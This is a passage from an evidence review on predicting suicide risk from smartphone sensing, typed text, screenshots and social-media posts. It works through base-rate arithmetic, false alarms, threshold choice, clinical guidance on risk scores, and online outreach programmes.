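Passive data would be most valuable on days when a patient does not answer a survey. But a study that relies on surveys to measure its outcome has no outcome for those days, so researchers cannot check the predictions. Studies that take their outcomes from interviews or medical records avoid this problem, and they include the most favourable result for phone sensors.

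In *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring*, Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues (2023) followed 225 psychiatric outpatients in Madrid who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For each half-hour of the day, a monitoring app recorded the distance travelled, the steps taken, whether the patient was at home and whether they used any app. The software sorted each patient's days into at most ten types, such as an active day out or a quiet day at home.

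The software then looked for a change in the mix of days. If someone who usually had five active days and two quiet ones a week switched to two active and five quiet, the software would estimate a high probability that their routine had changed. It raised a flag when the probability of a change within the past seven days exceeded a threshold. Over six months, 18 patients attempted suicide and 14 came to an emergency department for psychiatric care. The flags predicted these events a week ahead with an AUC of 0.78.

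This method compares patients with their own past, needs no survey answers, and can work when some days of data are missing. The evidence for it is weaker than one would think from the AUC. Nearly half of the events were emergency visits, which may have had nothing to do with suicide. The researchers tried 50 thresholds but did not choose one for use, and they did not test whether the phone data predicted events better than a patient's history or a simple survey. Büscher and colleagues rated the analysis as having a high risk of bias.

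When the adolescents in New York and Pittsburgh spent one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) more time at home than usual, their odds of a suicidal event in the following week were about twice as high (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.45). Neither the distance they travelled nor how they spread their time across places was reliably linked to these events. Events occurred in only about one week in a hundred, so even at doubled odds, the great majority of weeks would pass without one. The model based on time at home had an AUC of 0.64.

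Time at home was linked to suicidal thoughts in the same week but did not predict them in the following week. This is strange if staying at home really does precede suicidal events. Missing data might explain it, since the adolescents completed only 41% of the weekly surveys. A weekly average may also be too coarse to capture thoughts that come and go within hours. The link to events could also be due to chance, since there were only 33 events among 20 adolescents.

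In *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*, Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues (2026) estimated sleep from the motion data of 145 participants in the same project. When participants' bedtimes within a weekend were less regular than usual for them, their odds of suicidal thoughts were higher the next week (odds ratio 1.91). Weekly time in bed was associated with suicidal events the next week, but there were only 18 events among 11 adolescents, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01, almost no association, to 3.28. In a case series of seven adults, Mournet and colleagues found a link between a sleep measure and next-day suicidal thoughts in only one.

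Signals from the body look more promising in a recent review. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 studies published up to the end of 2025. All four studies of heart rhythm, breathing or skin conductance found some association with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This is partly because the reviewers counted a study as positive if any one measure was significantly associated with any one outcome, which is easier to achieve in studies that test many measures.

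Um and colleagues reported the highest AUC in the review, 0.89, in a Korean study of 39 patients and 20 healthy volunteers. Their model used both variation in the time between heartbeats and clinicians' ratings of how depressed the patients were. The outcome was one item on a depression rating scale, so the predictors and the outcome may have overlapped. The AUC therefore does not show how well wristband data alone would predict the outcome.

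Büscher and colleagues found serious weaknesses across the older studies. Nine of the eleven had a high risk of bias in how they measured suicidal thoughts or behaviour, often because they relied on a single question. Eight had a high risk of bias in their analysis. Only three tested their model on data they had not used to build it.

### Messages, typing and screenshots

A person may stay at home because they are in despair, have a cold or are revising for an exam. Researchers might be able to tell these reasons apart from the words on a person's phone, so several teams have collected what people type or see there.

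Glenn and colleagues (2020) analysed text messages from 33 young adults who had attempted suicide. In an interview, participants identified past attempts, periods of suicidal thoughts without an attempt, and periods of depressed or good mood. The researchers compared messages from the two weeks before each. Kim and colleagues report that angry language increased and positive language decreased more steeply before attempts than before the other periods, although the result for anger was only just significant (P = 0.049). Words about oneself did not reliably distinguish attempts from the other periods. In a similar study of 26 people by Ladis and colleagues (2023), neither messages about sleep nor texting at night was significantly linked to suicidal thoughts or attempts.

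Those studies looked back at messages after the events. *Boamente*, a Brazilian system whose name means "good mind", analyses text as the patient types it. Diniz, Fontenele and colleagues (2022) built a replacement keyboard for Android phones that sends every text of two or more words to a server. Software there counts the text as negative unless it contains a term associated with suicide, in which case a language model classifies it as positive or negative for suicidal ideation. The server then deletes the text, and the patient's therapist sees only the results on a dashboard.

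The classifier detected 95% of suicidal texts, with an AUC of 0.95, but it was tested on tweets. Three psychologists had labelled them, and Diniz and colleagues dropped all 1,513 tweets on which the psychologists disagreed. Private typing also contains half-finished thoughts, shopping lists and replies that make no sense without the other side of the conversation, so the scores do not show how the system would perform on it. The first filter would also miss despair expressed in words it does not look for.

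In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) recruited 79 adults in the American Midwest who had had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month. For 28 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while their phones were in use, which produced about 7.5 million images. Participants also received six surveys a day and answered 69% of them.

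Software extracted the text from each image and counted matches with 276 words and phrases from a dictionary designed to identify urgent messages to a crisis line. The researchers divided the dictionary into seven themes, including suicidal thoughts, hopelessness, sleep and seeking help. They added up the matches in each ten-minute block and compared the totals with responses to the next survey.

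People whose screens showed more language about suicidal thoughts tended to report such thoughts more often. People were also more likely to report suicidal planning when this language appeared on their screens more than usual for them. These relationships were very weak. Kim and colleagues report that the statistically significant correlations between word counts and suicidal ideation ranged from 0.05 to 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

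However, when words from the theme about suicide methods appeared more than usual, participants were less likely to report active suicidal thoughts. This theme matched text in 46% of the ten-minute blocks, compared with 9% for the theme about suicidal thoughts, probably because it included everyday words with innocent meanings. Participants were also less likely to report any passive suicidal thoughts when general language of distress appeared more than usual.

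Ammerman and colleagues fitted their models to the whole data set and did not test them on later weeks or on other people, so these associations are not yet predictions. They made 84 estimates, covering seven themes and three outcomes, with separate estimates for differences between people and changes within a person, and for whether an outcome occurred and how severe it was. Twelve were significant, two of them in the unexpected direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant results. Even a real association can be too weak to help with any single decision.

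In a later analysis of the same participants, the researchers tried to predict suicidal thoughts from the number of screenshots, the time of day and the day of the week. The AUC was only 0.52, barely better than chance, even though another paper from the group had found that people reported more suicidal thoughts after using their phones more than usual.

Case studies give a closer view of the days before a crisis. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examined five adolescents from the New York and Pittsburgh project who were hospitalised during the study for suicidal behaviour or intent. A keyboard app had recorded about 21,000 text entries per person over up to six months. The researchers counted suicide-related language with a word list, identified negative messages with a language model, and asked two clinicians to read the last ten days of text.

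In four of the five adolescents, suicide-related language and negative messages rose above the person's own average during those ten days. Suicide-related language increased most in the last five days, and one adolescent used it 11 times as often as usual on the day before going into hospital. But similar rises sometimes occurred during the calmer weeks too. The researchers chose only adolescents who went into hospital, so the study cannot show how often such a rise in other people is not followed by a crisis.

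The clinicians noticed things the software missed, especially conflicts with family and friends. This was partly because the programs, like many classifiers of posts, analyzed one entry at a time. The clinicians could also tell when adolescents seemed to be using suicidal language to shock friends and when they were asking for help, a difference the word list could not detect.

### Who is at risk, and when

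A monitoring system for patients already known to be at risk has to show when their risk rises, and a high AUC does not prove that it can. Suppose Lena, the invented patient from earlier, has suicidal thoughts on eight days out of ten, and another patient, Tom, has them on one day out of ten. A program that gives Lena the same high score every day and Tom the same low score every day reaches an AUC of 0.85 across their 20 days. But its scores don't distinguish the days when Lena has suicidal thoughts from the days when she doesn't, so her nurse would learn nothing new from them.

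Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect with the screenshots from Ammerman's study. A vision-language model analyses images and text together, so it can take account of a photograph, an app's layout or a warning banner. The researchers used 2.5 million screenshots from 70 people, taken within the two hours before the person answered a survey. They trained models to estimate from each screenshot whether the person would report active suicidal thoughts, and averaged the estimates for each survey.

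The researchers gave the models no survey answers as input, partly because a person tends to give similar answers to similar questions. In the main test, they trained the models on the first 70% of each person's surveys and used them to predict the remaining 30%. In another test, they trained the models on half of the participants and used them to predict the surveys of the other half.

| What the model had to do | AUC |
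|---|---|
| Rank later surveys from people in the training data | 0.83 |
| The same, with each person's predictions replaced by that person's average | 0.86 |
| Rank one person's surveys against each other (median of 39 people) | 0.70 |
| Rank surveys from people who were not in the training data | 0.50 |
| The same, using a crisis dictionary and a much simpler model | 0.62 |

The first score is high mostly because the model can tell people apart. When the researchers gave each person a single unchanging score, the AUC rose slightly. Within individuals, the model ranked a survey with suicidal thoughts above one without them about 70% of the time. This is better than chance, so the screenshots contain some information about when a person has suicidal thoughts. The estimate is rough because people contributed a median of only 13 surveys to the test. It also excludes 25 of the 64 people tested,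 who had reported suicidal thoughts in all of their test surveys or in none.

It is also unclear how much the screenshots add to patients' survey answers, which are much cheaper to collect. A clinic that had collected three weeks of surveys to train the model would already know how often each patient had suicidal thoughts. Jacobucci and colleagues compared their model with one based on the time of day and amount of phone use, rather than with a forecast from each person's earlier answers.

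Some of the images might have shown participants' survey answers. The screens that the model rated most worrying included pages that resembled a questionnaire. Participants received the study's questionnaires on their phones, and saw a list of crisis services whenever they reported active suicidal thoughts. If these screens remained in the data, the model could have learned from them. The effect was probably small, though, because a model that relied on visible survey answers should also have worked for new people, and this one did not.

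The failure with new people has two possible explanations. The signs of suicidal thinking on a phone may differ from person to person, so that late-night messaging reflects distress in one person and a night shift in another. It may also be that about 35 people are too few to learn patterns that many people share. Jacobucci and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct.

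*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) trained models on phone and smartwatch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about states such as mood, motivation and pleasure. This suggests that some signals carry over from one person to another, which is some reason to try larger samples. However, beating chance can still mean very low accuracy, and the models were not predicting suicidal thoughts.

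Location data showed a different pattern from screenshots. In Auerbach's study, adolescents were at higher risk in weeks when they spent more time at home than usual, but their average time at home did not reliably indicate which of them were at greater risk. A measure can therefore help identify when a person is at higher risk without helping identify which people are, or the reverse.

The first weeks after leaving hospital are particularly dangerous for patients, but the screenshot model needed about 20 days of each person's data before it made its first prediction. Surveys may become useful sooner. Kentopp and colleagues found that adding background information collected in hospital hardly improved their survey-based predictions, even in the first days after discharge.

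### Dropout, phones and small samples

Participants drop out faster than a long-term monitoring service could accept. In one study reviewed by Büscher and colleagues, young adults with a recent suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts wore a wristband on 66% of days and for 54% of all minutes over eight weeks, and 37% stopped before the end. In Barrigon's study, 52% of patients were still sending data after six months. These figures cover only people who agreed to join, and in another study, only a quarter of the adolescents approached after acute psychiatric care did.

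Gaps in the data matter more if they aren't random, and Ammerman and colleagues cite early evidence that people answer fewer surveys during a suicidal crisis. For the five adolescents who were hospitalized, typed text was available on 96% of the preceding days, location on 78%, survey data on 33% and usable sleep data on 9%. The best argument for collecting text is that it may keep arriving after people stop answering surveys.

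Other analyses found no sign that missing answers were linked to risk. In Kirshenbaum's study, adolescents who had suicidal events missed about as many weekly surveys as the others, but with only 11 such adolescents, only a large difference would have shown up. Jacobucci and colleagues found that their model estimated the same average risk before missed surveys as before completed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model would have to detect crises for which there is no survey answer.

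Researchers can also make surveys less tiring. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (2026) describes a study in which psychiatric outpatients in Madrid received only two to four questions a day, chosen at random from a pool of 34, for six months. But because no question comes up every day, the surveys could miss a short episode of suicidal thinking.

The data an app can collect depends largely on the phone's operating system. The screenshot study and *Boamente* both required Android phones. In Kirshenbaum's sample of American adolescents, 87% had iPhones, so neither tool would have worked for most of them. Barrigon and colleagues left out signals such as light and phone calls because some systems did not provide them or required extra permissions. They also had to turn away patients without a compatible phone.

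Software changes during a study cause further gaps. The app in the New York and Pittsburgh project began using the phones' own motion detection in mid-2020, about a year and a half after recruitment started, so only 153 of 223 participants supplied the data needed to estimate sleep. The researchers also discarded 16% of days because the sleep estimates were implausible, which can happen when someone leaves their phone outside the bedroom.

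There are also fewer independent samples than papers. The dictionary study, the screen-time study and the vision-language study all used the same 79 volunteers. The studies of location, sleep and language before hospital stays used the same 223 adolescents. Agreement between papers from one cohort is not replication, because anything unusual about those participants would affect all the papers' results.

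Most participants in this research have been female and, where studies reported race, white, so the models may not work equally well for other people. Jacobucci and colleagues cite a study in which the same movement patterns were associated with less depression among insured people but more depression among people who were unemployed, uninsured or on low incomes. A system that treated those patterns as reassuring for everyone would miss some of the people with the fewest other sources of help.

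### Messages written by other people

The participants in the screenshot study had agreed to the recording, but the friends, relatives and colleagues whose messages appeared on their screens had not. The app took a screenshot every five seconds, so it would capture a friend's confession, a photograph or an entire group chat whenever a participant had it open.

Ammerman and colleagues did not separate text participants had written from text they had received or read, which affects accuracy as well as privacy. If a friend writes that they want to die, the dictionary counts those words towards the participant's score. The message may well distress the participant, but the friend needs help first, and the study is not following the friend and has no agreed way to contact them.

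A keyboard app records only what the phone's owner types, so it doesn't capture other people's exact words, but it can still reveal private information about them. Many of the adolescents in the case studies were supporting vulnerable friends, and their replies revealed some of those friends' problems. In one case, the clinicians could tell from the participant's messages that a friend was suicidal, but the word list detected nothing because the participant had not used explicit language about suicide.

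Treves and colleagues used software to delete names, places, phone numbers and email addresses from the text, but they did not release it to other researchers because it might still identify people. A description of a fight at a particular party can identify somebody without naming them.

Jacobucci and colleagues propose analysing each screenshot on the phone, deleting it immediately and sending only a risk score to the clinic. Their smaller model had an AUC of 0.81, close to the larger model's 0.83, and they think current phones can run models of that size. But phones cannot yet train such a model. To adapt it to a new patient, the clinic would first have to upload screenshots to a server, including whatever other people had written during that period.

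Masking incoming messages would better protect third parties, but it might remove the context needed to tell a joke from a plea for help. Researchers could test this by running the same model with and without the other side of each conversation. Neither screenshot study reported such a test, so it is unknown how much the models' accuracy depends on messages from people who never agreed to take part.

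## From accuracy scores to false alarms: the arithmetic

The positive predictive value (the share of flags that are true cases) falls with the base rate, so a classifier that does well in a forum for distressed people can produce almost nothing but false alarms on an ordinary social network. Phone monitoring has the same problem, and so does using health records to predict suicide attempts and deaths. Researchers have argued for decades about whether clinicians should use those health-record predictions at all.

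### One classifier in different places

The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all posts that the classifier flags correctly, and the bottom is that share plus the share it flags wrongly.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96% screens 100,000 posts, one in ten of which expresses suicidal thoughts. That rate is close to the 10.3% that Liu and colleagues counted in the comments used to train their Weibo classifier. The hypothetical classifier flags 8,500 of the 10,000 suicidal posts and 4% of the other 90,000, which is 3,600, so about 70% of its 12,100 flags are correct. If only one post in a thousand is suicidal, it flags 85 of the 100 suicidal posts and 3,996 of the other 99,900, so only about 2% of its flags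 are correct.

| Suicidal posts | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,500 | 2,000 | 96% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 3,600 | 70% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 3,960 | 18% | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 3,996 | 2% | 0.04 |

When researchers take half of their test posts from a suicide forum, as Song and colleagues did, they are testing under the conditions in the top row. We can learn little about the bottom row from their F1 scores, even if the classifier performs exactly as well there.

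The classifier's specificity could be higher on an ordinary network than in a forum where nearly everyone writes about pain, because most posts there are about things like football or dinner, which it would rarely misclassify as suicidal. But for half of its flags to be right when one post in a thousand is suicidal, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand of the other posts, compared with 40 in a thousand in this example. Improving sensitivity alone would barely help, since a version that caught every suicidal post would still be right in only 2.4% of its flags.

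The positive likelihood ratio is a quicker way to do the same calculation. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.85 / 0.04, or about 21. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is suicidal by this ratio, raising them from 1:9 to about 21:9 in the forum and from 1:999 to about 21:999 on the ordinary network.

Scores can mislead in the same way as flags. Lena's post in the earlier example scored 0.83. Suppose the network had trained its classifier on a collection in which half of the posts were suicidal, and 83% of the posts with her score were suicidal, or odds of about 5 to 1. In a stream where one post in a thousand is suicidal, the same score would correspond to odds of about 5 to 999, or a chance of 0.5%. Staff can correct for this if they know both base rates, but if they copied a threshold from the training data, they would get far more false alarms than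 they expected.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If moderators read all 4,081 flagged posts, recognised 90% of the suicidal ones and cleared 95% of the rest, they would pass on about 77 true cases and 200 false alarms, making about 28% of these posts true cases. They would also miss eight or nine suicidal posts that the classifier had flagged. Review would help less if moderators tended to make the same mistakes as the software. Of the 95,919 posts not flagged by the classifier, only about one in 6,400 is suicidal.

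### A phone example

Büscher and colleagues report a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 69% for a phone-monitoring model that combined mood ratings and passive data from medical residents. If 50 of 1,000 monitored people have suicidal thoughts, a model with those rates would flag about 34 of them, along with about 294 of the other 950. About one in ten of the 328 flags would be right. A nurse who called everyone flagged would call almost a third of the group and still miss about 16 people with suicidal thoughts.

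Mood ratings alone had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 73%. They would find 35 of the 50 people, with nearly 40 fewer false alarms.

Phone studies usually follow patients at much higher risk. If 400 of the 1,000 had suicidal thoughts and the combined model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 454 people. Of these, 268 (59%) would have suicidal thoughts, but so would 132 of the 546 people it did not flag. With so many patients at risk, a clinic might reasonably call every patient and use the flags only to decide whom to call first.

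*Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* (2026) describes a group between these two. In a Brazilian emergency service for children and adolescents, a model predicted suicidal ideation with 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity, and 36% of the patients it flagged had suicidal thoughts. This implies that about one in seven of all patients had them. If only one in twenty did, about 16% of the flags would be correct.

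### Testing the same people every day

An app may score its user every day, and a social network may score everything a person posts. With a daily specificity of 96%, someone who is never at risk has a 4% chance of a false alarm each day. If errors on different days are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 30 days is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%, which leaves a 71% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a daily specificity of about 99.83%.

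In practice the errors are not independent, because whatever causes them tends to last. Someone who works nights, quotes song lyrics or swears a lot will probably do so again next week. Some models also use data from the past several days, so one odd weekend can affect the score until the following weekend.

Suppose that, among people who are never at risk, nine in ten have a 1% chance of a false alarm each day and the tenth has a 31% chance. The average is still 4%, so the daily specificity is still 96%, but only about a third of these people get a false alarm within the month. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but more than three-quarters of them now go to one person in ten, who gets about nine in the month.

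There is reason to worry about some of the people a system repeatedly flags by mistake. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* describes a model based on health records. It reports that most of the false positives had many strong risk factors, and recommends contacting these patients anyway. That makes sense if contact means offering care over the coming months, but the recommendation does not help a nurse decide which day to call.

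Classifiers also miss the same people repeatedly. If someone has ten suicidal days but never writes about how they feel, a classifier may miss all ten. If its misses were random, a classifier that caught half of suicidal days would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten.

### Where to set the threshold

Two American studies of health records illustrate the effect of changing the threshold. Both predicted suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit to a mental health specialist. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that the 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later attempts, and that 5.4% of patients with such scores attempted suicide. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023) reports that flagging only the top 1% caught 18% of attempts, but 11% of the flags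 were followed by an attempt.

Staff using the lower threshold would follow up about 19 flags for each attempt and miss 57% of attempts. With the higher threshold, they would follow up nine and miss 82%. The models were not identical, but better modelling seems unlikely to change these results much. In the 2023 study, the AUC ranged only from 0.846 to 0.858 between simple and elaborate models.

A simple formula links the best threshold to the response. Let B be the good done by contacting a person who is at risk, and C the harm done by contacting one who is not. Contact does more good than harm, on average, when the chance that the person is at risk is higher than:

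C / (B + C)

The ratios in these two examples are invented. If a helpline message does 100 times as much good when it is right as harm when it is wrong, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If a police visit does only four times as much good as harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Net benefit is the number of true cases found minus the number of false alarms multiplied by C / B. On the ordinary network, the invented classifier produced 85 correct flags and 3,996 false alarms. Sending a message to everyone flagged gives 85 − 3,996/100, a net benefit equivalent to helping 45 people. Sending the police gives 85 − 3,996/4, a net harm equivalent to failing 914 people. A network can use both responses if it sends messages at a low threshold and requires much stronger evidence, including a human reading, before anyone calls the police.

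A single threshold can also miss some groups far more often than others. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study led by Yates Coley that tested two models for predicting suicide after outpatient visits. One identified nearly half of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but only 7% among Black, Indigenous and other patients of colour. The other identified 41% among White patients and 3% among Black patients. Lowering the threshold for the groups with more missed cases would identify more of those cases, but would also give those groups more false alarms.

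### Predicting attempts and deaths

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny encountered the problem of predicting rare outcomes in 1983, when he followed patients to see which of them would die by suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of his high-risk predictions were false positives and that more than half of the deaths occurred in the low-risk group.

Larger data sets and newer methods have not removed the problem. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies, which tested 64 models on more than 14 million participants. Most models scored at least 0.80 on overall measures of accuracy, yet for deaths by suicide most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less. Simon's model, for example, predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86, but only 0.26% of patients with scores in the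 top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, about one in 385.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 studies, most of which used health records, insurance claims or national registers. It counted suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, and left out studies that relied on suicidal ideation or self-reports.

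| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

A cohort study follows a whole group to see who has the outcome. A case-control study starts with people who have had it and adds a chosen number of others for comparison, often one for each case. Cases are therefore overrepresented, which raises the positive predictive value, as it does on a suicide forum. In a French case-control study of emergency patients, a quarter of the sample were cases and 97% of the flags were right. If only 2.1% had been cases, the self-harm rate that Spittal and colleagues calculated from cohort studies, about 67% of the flags would have been right at the same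 sensitivity and specificity.

To avoid this distortion, Spittal and colleagues used base rates from the cohort studies to calculate all the predictive values in the table. The case-control studies still reported much higher sensitivity, so the design probably inflates the algorithms' measured performance in other ways too. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

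They also calculated what a flag would mean in different groups if the likelihood ratio were 10, roughly the best of their pooled results.

| Outcome | How many people it affects in a year | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
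| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The higher figures apply to a whole year, but clinicians usually want to know about the next days or weeks. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the share of correct flags would fall from 58% for the full year to 30% for the first four weeks.

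Phone monitoring covers still shorter periods. Among the adolescents whom Auerbach and colleagues followed, suicidal events occurred in about one week in a hundred. At that rate, if a system had a likelihood ratio of 10, about 9% of the weeks it flagged would include a suicidal event.

When the outcome is common, even a mediocre model can give useful flags. *Prediction of suicide attempts* describes a study of 1,818 emergency patients, in which 12.9% of those followed up attempted suicide within a month. The best model had an AUC of 0.77, well below the 0.85 that Simon and colleagues reported for attempts, but about 31% of its flags were right. The clinicians whose judgement it would support did worse, with an AUC of 0.67 for the following month and 0.60 for the following six months.

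### Guidance against risk scores

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who should receive intensive treatment. The algorithms would have classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and most places in an intensive programme would go to people who did not need them. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, the reviewers recommend assessing everyone's needs, treating the risk factors that can change, and offering effective aftercare to all. Nielssen and colleagues likewise want services to set an adequate standard of care and give it to every patient.

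NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) takes the same position, repeating the recommendations of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England. Under this guidance, clinicians should not use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment or leaves hospital. Instead, they should work out with each patient what makes that person more or less safe, and plan accordingly.

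NHS England reports that, of the people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, 80% had been rated as being at low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating is therefore poor grounds for sending someone away. The ratings may still be informative, depending on how many patients received each one. If clinicians had rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be almost five times as high as that of the other patients.

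The guidance also warns that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating soon goes out of date. Phone monitoring could in principle address this by updating its estimate every hour. But fewer people attempt suicide in any given hour or day than in a year, so the shorter the period a forecast covers, the larger the share of its alarms that are false.

*Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025) reports that guidelines in Australia and New Zealand also advise against using such assessments for prediction, but that clinicians still use them widely. According to *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, concluded in 2022 that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against screening the population for suicide risk.

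Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that the evidence review behind England's NICE guideline included very few studies and that its conclusions were firmer than those studies allowed.

### When a low predictive value is acceptable

A positive predictive value of 1% means 99 false alarms for every correct one, but that may be acceptable if the response to a flag is inexpensive and safe enough. Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, argue that researchers should judge a tool by its net benefit for a particular clinical decision, rather than by its sensitivity or positive predictive value. They thought the tools available at the time had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. They also argue that nobody can judge a better tool without knowing how well the treatment that follows a flag works.

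Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), put numbers on this argument. Kessler was one of the authors. They simulated American adults with a family doctor, among whom about 174 per 100,000 attempt suicide each year and 15 die by suicide. Everyone flagged had an assessment costing $76. The clinic then offered one of two treatments:

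- a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and reduced the risk of an attempt by 17%
- cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, which cost $1,088 and reduced the risk by 53%

The researchers counted a programme as good value if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. The phone calls met this standard if the prediction had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of at least 17%, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 0.8% for attempts or 0.07% for deaths. Therapy required a sensitivity of 36%, and positive predictive values of 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths.

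By this standard, several existing models are accurate enough to justify phone calls, and some may justify therapy. Doctors already offer preventive treatment for other conditions at similar levels of risk. Ross and colleagues note that American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of a stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. Most of those patients would not have a stroke that year even without the drugs.

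The expected benefit is small. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the phone calls would prevent about six attempts a year per 100,000 people, and one death about every two years. Staff would have to follow up roughly 5,000 people a year.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because most evidence on the treatments comes from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. The researchers had no evidence that the treatments work for outpatients flagged by a model. If the calls were half as effective as assumed, the required predictive value for attempts would double to 1.6%. If a health system would pay only $50,000 for a year of life in full health, the required sensitivity would rise from 17% to 57%. The calculation also leaves out harms such as stigma, for which there were no data. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot studies but not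 large-scale use.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, also accept that a low predictive value may not matter if the response is harmless and has other benefits. They object to dividing patients into high and low risk, because people just above and just below the threshold have almost the same risk but may get different care. They would rather give clinicians a probability and let them weigh it against the patient's circumstances.

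This only works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about ten in every hundred people given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that suicide researchers have almost entirely neglected calibration. They cite OxSATS, which estimates the risk of suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, as a model that has passed a calibration test, though they are not neutral judges because Fazel led its development. They also knew of no study that had measured whether using any suicide prediction model improved patients' outcomes.

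The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different uses. English guidance and Spittal and colleagues mainly address scores that decide who gets scarce treatment, where a patient can lose care because of a low score. Ross and colleagues considered giving people with high scores an extra phone call, without taking anything away from anyone else. A social network that sends helpline messages is closer to the second case, as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as a sign of safety.

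Even so, online flagging may not meet a threshold worked out for clinics. On an ordinary network, about 2% of the invented classifier's flags were correct, and a correct flag meant only that the post expressed suicidal thoughts. In the national survey figures given earlier, about one person attempted suicide for every six who had serious thoughts of it. If that ratio held for the writers of these posts, about 0.3% of the flags would identify someone who attempted suicide within the year, less than half of the 0.8% that Ross and colleagues required for phone calls. An automated message costs far less than a call, so it could be worthwhile at a lower rate, but only if it helps the people who receive it.

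## Programmes that contact the people they flag

Programmes in China and the United States have sent private messages to thousands of people whose posts seemed suicidal. About half of the recipients responded, and in one programme many of those who answered a questionnaire had never asked anyone for help. Two programmes publish counts of the suicides or suicide attempts they say they have prevented, but the counts come from rescuers' impressions of how a conversation went. None of the programmes compared the people it contacted with similar people it did not contact, so nobody knows how many lives they have saved.

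### A year of messages on Weibo

Liu and colleagues built their outreach programme, Proactive Suicide Prevention Online, around the comment section under the last Weibo post of a woman who died by suicide in 2012. Yang and colleagues also studied this comment section, which had more than 1.3 million comments by July 2018.

Five psychology postgraduates first read the 27,007 comments posted over four weeks in April 2017. They judged 2,786 (10.3%) to be suicidal. Of these, 81% expressed suicidal thoughts, 14% described a plan, and 5% indicated a recent attempt or a possible attempt within the next two weeks.

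The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on these comments and 10,000 of the others. The best one used short sequences of words, a list of suicide-related terms compiled by experts, and features linked to depression and personality. Adding the experts' terms and the psychological features raised recall from 78% to 85% and lowered precision from 88% to 85%. This trade-off is sensible if sending someone an unneeded message does little harm.

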